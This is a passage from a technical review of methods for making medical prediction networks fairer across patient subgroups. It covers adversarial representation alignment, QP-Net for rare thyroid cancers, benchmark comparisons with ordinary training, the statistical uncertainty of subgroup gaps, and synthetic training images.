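With prevalences of 10% and 30%, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one subgroup has an error rate of 10% or more. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the limit applies to every architecture and any amount of data. Even a network that knew every diagnosis would have to make these errors per 100 patients in each subgroup:

| Share flagged in both | Errors at 10% prevalence | Errors at 30% prevalence |
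|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 20 missed cases |
| 20% | 10 false alarms | 10 missed cases |
| 30% | 20 false alarms | none |

All three options meet the bound exactly, and training that minimises the average loss will favour the larger subgroup. If the high-prevalence subgroup makes up only 5% of patients, flagging 10% of everyone gives an overall error rate of 1% but misses two-thirds of the ill patients in that subgroup.

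The bound is less informative about weaker networks. The earlier example network, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, has error rates of 11% and 13% at these prevalences. These already add up to 24 points without demographic parity, which is above the bound of 20, so the bound does not show how much accuracy the network would lose under parity. Allowing the flagged shares to differ also loosens the bound; a permitted difference of 5 points lowers it to 15.

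Zhao and Gordon used US census records to test DANN on predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did, so full invariance would force the error rates for the two groups to add up to at least 19.7 percentage points.

| Adversary weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in error rates | Difference in share flagged |
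|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 11.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the difference in flagged shares and added 2 points to the summed error. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the difference by only another 0.4 points and added 6.5 points to the summed error. The difference in error rates between men and women hardly changed at any weight.

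A second theorem in the same paper helps explain why. It shows that the difference in error rates is at most the sum of three quantities: the noise in the two subgroups' labels, the remaining difference between their representations, and the difference between the best decision rules for each subgroup. Alignment directly reduces only the difference between representations, so it should equalise error rates when labels are reliable and a given finding means the same thing in both subgroups.

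### Aligning patients within each diagnosis

The label-conditioned version, CDANN, compares only patients with the same diagnosis. Zhao, Coston and colleagues use two adversaries. One tries to tell the subgroups apart among ill patients and the other among healthy patients:

minimise over f and h, maximise over a₁ and a₀: L_disease − λ · (L_group among the ill + L_group among the healthy)

At the optimum, ill patients have the same distribution of representations in both subgroups, and so do healthy patients. The disease head therefore has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both subgroups, which is equalized odds. Developers can condition MMD in the same way by computing it separately for each diagnosis.

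This avoids the bound because the flagged shares no longer have to match. If both subgroups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), then

q_B − q_A = (p_B − p_A) · (TPR − FPR)

For a perfect network, the last factor is 1, so the shares of patients flagged in the two groups differ by exactly the difference in prevalence, and the bound on the errors falls to zero. The network in the earlier example flagged 17% of one group and 31% of the other, and this 14-point gap lowers the bound from 20 points to 6.

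A lower bound makes accuracy possible but does not guarantee it, so training must still reduce the disease loss. Zhao and colleagues replace the average loss with the sum of the false negative and false positive rates, which keeps a large number of healthy patients from outweighing a few ill ones. On the imbalanced dataset in their experiments, their method was the only one that equalised overall error rates between groups, but it lost accuracy in doing so.

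Other versions add another adversary. In the design that *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes, this adversary compares the groups after the diagnoses are reweighted to count equally. If the adversaries for the separate diagnoses find no difference between the groups, neither can this one, so it adds to the training penalty without changing the criterion.

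Like any method that equalises error rates, CDANN conflicts with calibration when prevalence differs between subgroups. If a representation is four times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones, a patient with that representation has a 31% risk of disease in a subgroup with 10% prevalence and a 63% risk in one with 30% prevalence, but a shared disease head gives both patients the same score. Alignment within each diagnosis worsened calibration in this way in the edema classifiers of Parikh and colleagues. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) states that, in transfer between datasets, alignment within each label also preserves the link between representation and label only if the prevalence stays the same.

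*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced CDAN, which has a similar name but a different effect. Its adversary receives the network's own predictions instead of the true diagnoses, because the original problem has no diagnoses in the target domain. These predictions are computed from the representation, so matching the two together still makes the representations match overall, and the optimum is demographic parity, not equalized odds.

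### QP-Net and rare thyroid cancers

The largest clinical test of these tools uses ultrasound. Yao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement*, collected 360,455 images of thyroid nodules from 123,301 patients at nine leading hospitals and one community hospital in China. The network classified nodules as malignant or benign. Of the cancers, 95.9% were papillary, 3.3% follicular and 0.8% medullary. Under ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.273 lower for follicular than for papillary cancer, which implies a follicular AUROC of roughly 0.6, not far above chance. Separate networks for each subtype did better, but performance on the rare subtypes still lagged.

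To test whether the imbalance itself caused the gap, the researchers kept the number of rare-subtype images fixed and added more and more papillary images. The AUROC for the rare subtypes rose and then fell, as did the AUROC for community-hospital images when the share from the leading hospitals grew. Yao and colleagues treat the fall as a sign of unfairness, so they propose the criterion that adding data from one subgroup should not make the model worse for any other. Their analysis of the network's layers gives a possible explanation, which is that features learned from the majority helped the rare subgroups in the middle layers (roughly 7 to 14) but hurt them in the last ones (15 to 17), where the network turns general image features into a diagnosis.

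Their remedy, QP-Net, starts from the ordinary network and continues training with a loss of five terms:

L = δ · L_majority + (1 − δ) · L_minority − γ₁ · L_group + γ₂ · L_MMD + γ₃ · L_BSS

The first two terms are the diagnostic losses for the two subgroups. The weight δ depends on how the majority's AUROC now compares with its AUROC in the original network:

δ = 1 / (1 + exp((AUROC now − AUROC originally) / 0.05))

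If the majority's AUROC has not fallen, δ is 0.5. If it has fallen by 0.05, δ rises to 0.73 and training concentrates on restoring it. This discourages levelling down but doesn't rule it out. The third term is DANN's adversary and the fourth is MMD. The last, batch spectral shrinkage, penalises the directions in which a batch's representations vary least, on the theory that these weak features transfer badly between groups.

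Both alignment terms ignore the diagnosis, so they push towards demographic parity, and the invariance bound would normally be above zero. But before training, Yao and colleagues gave every subgroup the same ratio of benign to malignant images. Equal prevalence reduces the bound to zero, so alignment need not cause any errors. The scores also reflect this artificial prevalence, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them before interpreting them as risks.

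QP-Net raised the AUROC by 0.213 for follicular cancer, 0.112 for medullary cancer and 0.173 for the community hospital, without lowering it for the majority subgroups. The AUROC gap between papillary and follicular cancer shrank from 0.273 to 0.070. In a repeat of the learning curve experiment, adding majority data kept improving the results for the rare subgroups. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted risks, improved for the rare subgroups and got slightly worse for the majority. QP-Net also raised the AUROC for smaller subgroups in two public datasets, including patients over 80 and Black women in CheXpert, and women in a skin image dataset.

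These gains are far larger than most fairness methods report, and they come from helping the worse-served subgroup. It is less clear how much alignment contributed, because the main comparison is between the complete QP-Net and ordinary training, and the reweighting alone gives rare cancers far more influence. The paper also describes the AUROC that controls δ as test performance. If the researchers computed it on the patients in the final evaluation, the results are somewhat too favourable.

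Tumour subtype also differs from age or sex because it is unknown when a patient arrives. Pathologists determine it from tissue after someone has already suspected cancer. QP-Net uses the subtype only in training and discards the adversary afterwards, so it still works when the subtype is unknown. But a hospital could not set a separate threshold for follicular cancer, or warn a patient before the scan that the network works less well for her subtype.

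The fairness criteria also change meaning when the groups are cancer subtypes. A benign nodule has no cancer subtype, so there is no false positive rate for "patients with follicular cancer", and equalized odds does not apply. Only sensitivity can be compared between subtypes. A network that misses follicular cancers is dangerous and worth correcting, whether or not the problem is called unfairness. But the result is weak evidence about groups defined by sex or race, where prevalence can differ and false positives and false negatives both matter. The comparison between hospitals is closer to the usual fairness problem, because the hospital is known for every patient.

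### When a subgroup has no ill patients

Alignment within each diagnosis needs ill patients from every subgroup. *AI Fairness via Domain Adaption Application to AMD Detection* (Joshi and Burlina, 2020) studied a case in which one subgroup had no ill patients. A network was trained to detect age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, on images from white and African American patients. Half of the 3,686 images from white patients showed the disease, but all 3,686 from African American patients were healthy. A label-conditioned adversary could not have compared ill patients across the two subgroups. DANN would have had to align a subgroup with 50% prevalence with one with 0%. If it had fully succeeded, the two subgroups' error rates on the training data would have added up to at least 50 percentage points.

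The paper calls its method domain adaptation, but the method creates new images instead of aligning representations. The researchers first trained an image generator on the training data to produce retinal images. They then took generated images of healthy African American retinas and changed the generator's internal description of each image step by step, towards what a classifier labelled as diseased. They aimed to add lesions without changing the blood vessels or other features. Finally, they retrained the diagnostic network on the enlarged training set.

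| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White patients, half of them ill (154 images) | 80.5% correct | 85.7% correct |
| African American patients, half of them ill (154 images) | 63.0% | 79.9% |
| African American patients, all ill (614 images) | 42.5% | 54.2% |

The gap in accuracy on the balanced test shrank from 17.5 to 5.8 points, and accuracy rose for both groups. But in the larger set of ill patients, the improved network still missed the disease in 46% of African American patients (a sensitivity of 54%). This may be because the generator was trained on lesions only from white patients' eyes, so it could not reproduce how lesions look in other patients. The researchers created the imbalance on purpose by leaving real images of ill African American patients out of training. A developer who has such images should use them.

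### Hiding ethnicity and hospital from a COVID-19 test

An adversary can also be applied to the final prediction instead of the representation. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) used this design to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. The adversary was given the network's risk score and the true diagnosis, and trained to predict the patient's ethnicity. If it can do no better than guess, infected patients have the same distribution of scores in every ethnic group, and so do uninfected patients, which means that equalized odds holds at every threshold. This constraint is weaker than CDANN's, because the representation may still encode ethnicity as long as the score does not.

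The researchers also changed the loss. With L_P for the predictor, L_A for the adversary and α for the adversary's weight, it is

L = L_P + L_P / L_A − α · L_A

The middle term is large while the adversary predicts well, so early in training it pushes the predictor to increase the adversary's error. The term shrinks as L_P falls and L_A rises. This relies on the adversary being accurate from the start.

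They trained the network on patients from Oxford's hospitals and tested it on later Oxford patients and on three other hospital groups in England, 72,223 patients in all. The table shows the standard deviation of each rate across ethnic groups, in percentage points. A value of 0 would mean equalized odds.

| Hospital group | True positive rate, ordinary | True positive rate, adversarial | False positive rate, ordinary | False positive rate, adversarial |
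|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 3.9 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Portsmouth | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Birmingham | 9.9 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Bedfordshire | 9.6 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 9.7 |

The method changed the AUROC by at most 0.01 anywhere, so it had little effect on overall performance. Outside Oxford, it also reduced the spread in true positive rates by only about 0.1 points at each hospital group, a change that chance could easily produce. Bedfordshire had only 36 Black patients, and if they were infected at the average rate, about four had COVID-19. Detecting one more case would have raised that group's true positive rate by 25 points. Yang, Soltan and colleagues report that adversarial training significantly changed the network's scores, but retraining tends to change scores anyway, and that result doesn't show whether the gaps narrowed. Many patients also had no stated ethnicity (18% in the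 later Oxford data), and the adversary had to treat them as a separate group.

A second experiment used the hospital group as the sensitive attribute. The researchers pooled all four sources, trained on 150,304 visits and tested on 37,577. The spread in true positive rates fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points and the spread in false positive rates from 5.3 to 4.8, while the AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.902. The reductions in spread are encouraging but small, and Oxford supplied 74% of the training data while Bedfordshire supplied 0.6%.

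### Mixed and null results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested alignment more sceptically. In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) decided in advance to count a fairness method as successful only if it narrowed the AUROC gap between subgroups and lowered the overall AUROC by no more than 0.02. They applied gradient reversal to two ordinary classifiers and two quantum classifiers simulated on conventional computers. The classifiers had to recognise malignant skin lesions across three ranges of skin tone, and pleural effusion in CheXpert across three age groups.

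| Task | Classifier | Change in overall AUROC | Change in AUROC gap | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Support vector machine | −0.016 | −0.076 | yes |
| Skin lesions | Small neural network | +0.005 | −0.067 | yes |
| Skin lesions | Quantum support vector machine | +0.009 | −0.124 | yes |
| Skin lesions | Quantum neural network | −0.042 | −0.148 | no |
| Effusion | Support vector machine | 0.000 | −0.090 | yes |
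| Effusion | Small neural network | −0.021 | −0.003 | no |
| Effusion | Quantum support vector machine | −0.005 | −0.007 | yes |
| Effusion | Quantum neural network | +0.030 | +0.027 | no |

The gap narrowed in seven of eight cases, and five met both conditions. The case with the largest reduction did not meet both. In that case, the quantum neural network ended with a gap of only 0.011 between skin tones and an overall AUROC of 0.695. The researchers did not compute each group's AUROC after gradient reversal, but the AUROC for patients with light skin had been 0.840 and almost certainly fell substantially. This was probably levelling down, yet the model would have ranked as the fairest in the skin experiment if judged by the gap alone.

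Another set of runs could turn some successes into failures, because the overall AUROC had a standard deviation across five runs of about 0.03 on X-rays and 0.05 on skin images, which is more than the 0.02 margin. Full invariance to age would also force errors on the X-rays. Effusion was present in 28.5% of patients up to 40 and 45.6% of those over 60, so a network that flagged the same share of each group would have error rates in the two groups adding up to at least 17 percentage points. Whether to remove age information depends on why age predicts the disease.

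A better feature extractor made more difference than any fairness method. The classifiers in the table used features from a network trained on everyday photographs, and their AUROC for patients up to 40 was between 0.52 and 0.65 before gradient reversal. No fairness method that Franco and colleagues tried brought the gap between age groups below 0.18. EVA-X, a large model built for chest X-rays, had a gap of 0.04 and an overall AUROC of 0.925 without any fairness method.

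*Domain adaptive uplift modeling across heterogeneous mental health cohorts* (Emran and Al Islam, 2026) found no reliable benefit from domain adaptation. The study covered 881 medical students, 824 people under quarantine and 919 psychiatric patients. Emran and Al Islam built a network to estimate how much a stressful exposure raises each person's risk of getting worse, so that services could decide whom to follow up. They trained it on two of the populations, tested it on the third, and compared no adaptation with four alignment methods: DANN, CDAN, MMD and CORAL, which matches the covariances of the features.

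The average ranking score, where 0 is chance and higher is better, was 0.68 without adaptation and between 0.76 and 0.88 with it. But the standard deviation across 15 runs was between 2.3 and 2.9, many times the differences between methods. The median improvement from DANN was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.51. The gaps by gender and education were mostly small from the start, and DANN did not consistently narrow them. The results also depended heavily on how the adversary's weight was set. Raising it along an S-shaped curve gave an average score of 1.33, compared with 0.56 for a fixed weight and −0.19 for a steady linear rise.

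This null result is weak evidence against alignment in general, because alignment had little chance of working on these data. The three populations shared hardly any measurements beyond age and gender. Only the students had burnout scores, and only the psychiatric patients had brain recordings. The researchers filled the missing columns with a constant, which makes a person's population easy to recognise. An extractor can hide the population only by ignoring those columns.

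The psychiatric data also had a flaw that alignment could not fix. The "exposure" was a diagnosis of anxiety and the "outcome" a diagnosis of depression, both taken from a field that listed one main disorder per patient. So none of the 157 patients with anxiety were recorded as having depression, compared with 262 of the other 762, and anxiety appeared to protect people from depression. The same diagnoses were among the network's inputs, and it ranked these patients worse than chance. Emran and Al Islam advise researchers to check how often the outcome occurs among exposed people before interpreting such a model.

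## Comparisons with ordinary training

Most results so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with an ordinary network trained by the same researchers. This comparison can favor the new method, because the researchers may have tuned it more carefully than the ordinary network. Benchmarks reduce this problem by running many methods on the same patients and tuning all of them, including ordinary training. In these benchmarks, hardly any method reliably beats ordinary training on patients like those in the training data, even for the subgroups that ordinary training serves worst.

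### Hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, followed up the Stanford study of penalties by testing methods that try to raise performance in the worst-served subgroup instead of equalising it. They set five prediction tasks. From the records of 212,140 Stanford patients, networks predicted at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, stay at least seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. From the first 48 hours of intensive care, networks predicted death in hospital for 21,139 patients in Boston and 30,680 patients across the United States. The researchers divided patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared pooled training, which is ordinary training on everyone, with four alternatives:

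- separate models, each of which learns from one subgroup alone
- balanced sampling, in which every training batch contains equal numbers from each subgroup
- worst-group selection, in which developers decide when to stop training and which settings to keep by checking the worst-served subgroup
- worst-group training, in five versions

The pooled Stanford model for death in hospital had an AUROC of 0.83, but it left room for improvement. The AUROC was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. It was 0.89 at ages 30 to 44 and only 0.73 in both the youngest and the oldest group. None of the alternatives consistently did better than this model, and the main exceptions were small:

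| Alternative | Subgroup | Improvement over pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Ages 18–29 | Calibration error lower by 0.0030 |
| Separate models | Ages 30–44 | Calibration error lower by 0.0027 |
| Balanced sampling | Black patients | Calibration error lower by 0.0035 |
| Worst-group selection | Women | AUROC higher by 0.007 |
| Worst-group selection | Other race or ethnicity | AUROC higher by 0.013 |
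| Worst-group training | Ages 75–89 | Calibration error lower by 0.0037 |

The gain for Black patients matters more than its size suggests, because balanced sampling removed about half of a fairly large error. The pooled model's predicted risks for these patients were off by 0.65 percentage points on average, compared with a death rate of only 2.0%. Worst-group selection, by contrast, helped women, whose risks the model already ranked more accurately than men's, and worsened calibration overall.

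Some of these exceptions are probably due to chance, because there are not many more of them than chance alone would produce. The 13 subgroups and three performance measures give 39 comparisons for each alternative. If an alternative made no difference, about one of the 39 would still show a significant improvement at the 95% level, and about one a significant deterioration.

Separate models and some versions of worst-group training improved overall calibration for length-of-stay predictions. No method improved on pooled training for readmission, and pooled training did best in both intensive-care datasets.

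Worst-group training also has a weakness on these data, because a subgroup's loss depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Suppose a network predicts the average death rate of their age group for every patient. Its loss is 0.17 for patients aged 75 to 89, of whom 4.1% died, and 0.04 for patients aged 18 to 29, of whom 0.7% died. Worst-group training therefore concentrates on the oldest patients, although the pooled model ranked patients by risk just as badly within the youngest group. One of the five versions of worst-group training subtracts this baseline loss from each subgroup's loss. When the subgroups were age groups, worst-group training lowered the AUROC and worsened calibration, mainly for younger patients, and the version with the subtraction reduced performance least.

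Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers who want better predictions for a subgroup may need to collect records from more patients in that subgroup or add measurements that make the outcome easier to predict. They do not claim that pooled training is enough to make a model equitable. Their datasets were large, and they note that the alternatives might help more with small datasets or when one subgroup is extremely rare.

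### Medical images

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) similarly compared ordinary training with ten alternatives on ten imaging datasets, which ranged from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. The alternatives included a separate head for each subgroup on a shared extractor, adversarial training, the label-conditioned alignment of Zhao, Coston and colleagues, worst-group training, and resampling, which shows the network every subgroup equally often. The study trained more than 7,000 networks and repeated each experiment with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting state and the order in which it sees the images.

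The researchers ranked the methods on each combination of dataset and sensitive attribute, then tested whether the average ranks differed. No method ranked significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUROC, the AUROC gap, or the AUROC of the worst-served subgroup. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and never uses the sensitive attribute, had the best average rank for both overall and worst-subgroup AUROC.

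MEDFAIR's non-significant result is good evidence against a large, general advantage over ordinary training, but the study could have missed a modest one. With 11 methods and about 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, the standard formula for this test requires a lead of about 3.4 places in average rank for significance, so a method that usually finished two places above ordinary training would fall short. Half of the datasets also have at most 550 images or scans, so chance strongly affects the rankings on them.

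The choice between trained networks made a clearer difference. Developers usually train a network many times with different settings and keep one version. Suppose three versions have these AUROCs, and subgroup A supplies most of the patients:

| Version | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A developer who selects by overall performance will probably keep version 1, and one who selects only by the gap will keep version 3, which is worse than version 2 for every subgroup. Zong and colleagues tested a rule that discards any version that another matches or beats in every subgroup, then keeps the one with the best result for the worst-served subgroup, which here is version 2. Applied to ordinary networks, this rule gave significantly better worst-group AUROCs than selection by overall performance, with no significant loss overall.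 On hospital records, worst-group selection did not have that benefit, so developers should check it on their own data. But the rule needs no new training method, and researchers who apply it only to their own method will credit the method with gains that come from the rule.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, applying worst-group selection to every method. The best simple alternative was balancing, which shows the network equal numbers of patients from each subgroup. It sometimes beat ordinary training, especially on AUROC, and none of the more complicated methods significantly beat it on any measure. Two methods that give extra weight to patients the network classifies badly, without using subgroup labels, tended to do worse and were poorly calibrated.

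Three of the methods penalised departures from equalized odds. As the researchers raised the penalty weight, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity between ethnic groups fell to zero. But no performance measure improved for any group without a loss on another measure, and at the weights that closed the gaps, AUROC and calibration were much worse. These results on images match what the first Stanford study found on hospital records.

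*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports a more favourable result. Removing demographic shortcuts narrowed gaps between demographic groups at the training hospitals and maintained overall performance, though other clinically important measures got worse. The benchmarks do not contradict this, because they mainly tested for better performance in the worst-served subgroup, which is harder to achieve than a smaller gap.

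Zhang and colleagues also found errors in the labels, a problem that no training method could have solved. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that the automatic labelling software had marked "no finding", and agreed with only 64.1% of those labels. The labels were about equally accurate for women and men and across ethnic groups, but they were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. The networks also performed worst on the oldest patients, so part of the age gap may come from the labels.

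### Foundation models

Many developers now adapt a foundation model to a clinical task. A foundation model is a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, often without diagnoses. In *FairMedFM*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 20 such models on 17 datasets and found gaps between patient groups in most of them. On a given dataset, different models tended to perform better for the same sex, which suggests that the gaps came largely from the data.

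They also added fairness methods to two ways of adapting a foundation model. The first trains only a linear head and leaves the model itself unchanged. The second, LoRA, also makes small adjustments inside the model. The results below are averages over chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images.

| Adaptation | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 0.7551 | 0.7604 | 0.0053 |
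| LoRA | 0.8325 | 0.8130 | 0.0195 |
| LoRA with worst-group training | 0.7995 | 0.7873 | 0.0122 |
| LoRA with adversarial training | 0.8008 | 0.8070 | 0.0062 |
| LoRA with resampling | 0.8432 | 0.8246 | 0.0186 |

Worst-group and adversarial training narrowed the gap between the sexes by making the model perform worse for both than with LoRA alone. Resampling was the only addition that improved performance for both sexes, but it hardly changed the gap and made calibration less equal. Moving from a linear head to LoRA raised the AUROC by 0.08 for women and 0.05 for men, far more than any fairness method did, although it widened the gap.

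The gaps in the table may also be smaller than those on individual datasets. Each is the difference between the average for women and the average for men across datasets, so a gap favouring women on one dataset can cancel out a gap favouring men on another. Networks tended to do better for women on MIMIC-CXR and better for men on the retinal images.

Better adaptation does not reliably narrow gaps either. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) adapted RAD-DINO to eight labels in MIMIC-CXR for *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. A module that combined information from several layers was the most accurate on all eight. For pneumonia, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for a linear head. It had a smaller gap by race than the linear head for lung lesions, but a larger gap by type of X-ray view for atelectasis. Versions that used only the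 early layers encoded race least, yet they had some of the largest gaps. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure subgroup performance separately for each task.

A small gap can also mean that a model performs poorly for everyone. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), several general and medical models that process both images and text had small gaps on MIMIC-CXR but were much less accurate overall than the best models. An adversarial fairness method scored 9.36 on GREEN, which measures the accuracy of generated radiology reports, while the paper's own method scored 34.32. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026) describes a breast MRI competition that gave fairness and accuracy equal weight. It warns that equal weighting can favour models that predict little better than chance, and suggests giving fairness more weight as models become more accurate.

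### How large a gap chance can produce

Subgroup results are often less certain than the size of a dataset suggests, because sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the outcome. The Stanford records include 8,189 Black patients, of whom 1.99% died in hospital. A quarter of all patients went into the test set, which would therefore contain about 2,050 Black patients but only 41 deaths. Suppose a network flags about 80% of those 41 patients. The standard error of a proportion s measured on n patients is

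√(s · (1 − s) / n) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 41) = 0.0625

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 68% to 92%.

For the gap, the uncertainty in the comparison group counts too. The test set would contain about 560 deaths among white patients, which gives a standard error of 0.0169 at the same sensitivity. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.0625² + 0.0169²) = 0.0647

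Even if the true sensitivity were 80% in both groups, the measured gap would average about 5 percentage points, and would exceed about 13 points in one test set in 20. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require about 440 deaths among Black patients, and therefore about 22,000 Black patients in the test set alone.

Chance also tends to inflate reported gaps. Most papers report the size of a gap without saying which group is ahead, so random error can make a true gap of zero look larger but never smaller. The effect grows when researchers report the difference between the best and worst of five groups. If they pick out the largest gap of an ordinary network and then retrain the network with a new method, that gap will often shrink even if the method does nothing to reduce it.

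Comparing two networks on the same patients is more precise, because patients both networks classify the same way cancel out. But small numbers are still a problem. If a new network flags three more of the 41 patients and misses none that the old one flagged, sensitivity rises by 7 points, but three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

Results also vary when a network is retrained, and an interval based on a single trained network leaves out this variation. To account for both sources of variation, Pfohl et al. and Zhang et al. trained five networks for each setting, repeatedly drew random samples of the test patients, and calculated the intervals from all the results together.

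### Papers that report large gains

Recent papers still report much larger improvements than the benchmarks found. Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026), in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*, observe that a few numbers in a network's representation can respond both to disease and to being older or male. They use a penalty that spreads the evidence for disease over the whole representation. To compute it, the software averages each number across patients, giving more weight to those with a high predicted risk, and takes the variance of these averages. The method does not need the sensitive attribute.

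| Data | Gap | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Sensitivity, by age | 10.8 points | 0.9 |
| Skin images | Sensitivity, by sex | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Skin images | False positive rate, by age | 12.8 | 12.3 |
| Retinal maps | False positive rate, by race | 15.7 | 10.7 |
| Retinal maps | False positive rate, by sex | 2.2 | 4.8 |

On the skin images, the gaps in sensitivity almost disappeared and the AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.903. On the retinal maps, the AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.817 and one gap more than doubled.

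Shoby and colleagues' comparison is much less demanding than those in the benchmarks. They compared their method with a single ordinary network, used the same fixed learning rate for both, and reported neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals. They report the gaps but not each subgroup's sensitivity, so the skin result could include some levelling down. The retinal test set has about 220 patients of each race, roughly half of them healthy. One false alarm therefore changes a group's false positive rate by almost a percentage point, and the 5-point reduction in the gap by race could come from five or six patients. The reductions on skin images are larger and may well be real, but the experiment needs repeating with other random seeds and with balanced training as a comparison.

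*MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger comparison. Its network detects glaucoma from two kinds of retinal scan. Training gives larger updates to the part of the network that learns more slowly from its kind of scan, and to subgroups whose AUROC lags. The researchers tuned all the methods over comparable ranges and selected them with the same rule. They also included CGGM, which balances the two kinds of scan but ignores subgroups.

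| Method | AUROC, Asian patients | AUROC, Black patients | AUROC, white patients | Equalized odds gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with both scans | 0.855 | 0.805 | 0.826 | 15.4 points |
| CGGM | 0.891 | 0.824 | 0.852 | 13.6 |
| MultiFair | 0.890 | 0.832 | 0.860 | 14.5 |

MultiFair improved on the ordinary network for every racial group, so it did not level down. But CGGM, which has no fairness component, achieved most of the same improvement. The equalized odds gap hardly changed, and MultiFair's gap had a standard deviation of 6.7 points between runs. The fairness component may have added about 0.01 to the AUROC for Black and white patients. The larger benefit came from better use of the scans, which fits the finding on hospital records that better information helps more than a different training objective.

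Expressing a gain as a percentage, such as FERI's 72% reduction for demographic parity by sex, can also make it look larger, especially when the original gap is small. Chance and retraining also have the largest relative effect on small gaps.

### Synthetic images for scarce groups

If more data are the most promising remedy, developers might generate them. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, proposed this for conditions and subgroups with few images, where collecting and labelling more can be too expensive or practically impossible. They used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images, and added the generated images to the training data. *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* applies a similar idea to intensive-care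 records and describes settings in which generated records can make predictions fairer.

In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to three kinds of medical image. They trained it more often on rare combinations of disease and subgroup. They also asked physicians which of two generated images better matched a description, such as a patient over 75 with dementia, and trained the generator to produce images more like the preferred ones. They then trained a classifier on both real and generated images. The table gives the classifier's equal opportunity gap.

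| Training images | Skin, by skin tone | Chest X-ray, by sex | Brain MRI, by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 7.56 | 0.61 | 1.68 |
| Real and ordinary Stable Diffusion | 8.19 | 0.43 | 1.87 |
| Real and FairGen | 2.70 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Ordinary Stable Diffusion images widened the gap for skin and brain images, probably because an ordinary generator learns the imbalances in its training data. FairGen narrowed the gap for skin images, brain images and chest X-rays. On chest X-rays, the AUROC for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74, close to the baseline model's 0.76 for women, and Li and colleagues report that the gain came mainly from the worse-served group. The 80% improvement in fairness they highlight for chest X-rays covers four measures, but the equal opportunity gap fell by only 20%, and ordinary Stable Diffusion reduced that gap more.

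It is also unclear how much the generated images contributed, because the classifier gave more weight to subgroups in which it was less accurate. Two subgroups with accuracies of 80% and 60%, for example, would have weights of 0.86 and 1.14. Reweighting alone can narrow gaps, so a fair test would apply it to the real images as well. The datasets are also small. Only 10.6% of the 2,150 skin images show dark skin, or about 230 images for five diseases, and the 1,234 brain images are slices from 150 people.

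A generator can produce variations on its training images, and physicians' preferences add some outside knowledge, but neither replaces images of new patients. In the macular degeneration experiment, the generator's training images showed lesions only in white patients' eyes. Li and colleagues gave experts 20 pairs of each image type, each with one real and one generated image, and asked which showed the disease better. The experts chose the generated image in 17 pairs of skin images, 11 pairs of chest X-rays and only 5 pairs of brain scans. The generated brain scans may therefore show dementia less clearly than real ones, and a developer who added many of them for older patients could be giving that group the least informative training images.

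## Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

The benchmarks mostly tested networks on held-out patients from the same datasets used for training. But a hospital often buys a network that a company trained on other hospitals' patients. Any difference between the training patients or data and those at the new hospital is a distribution shift, which can reopen a fairness gap that the developers had closed.

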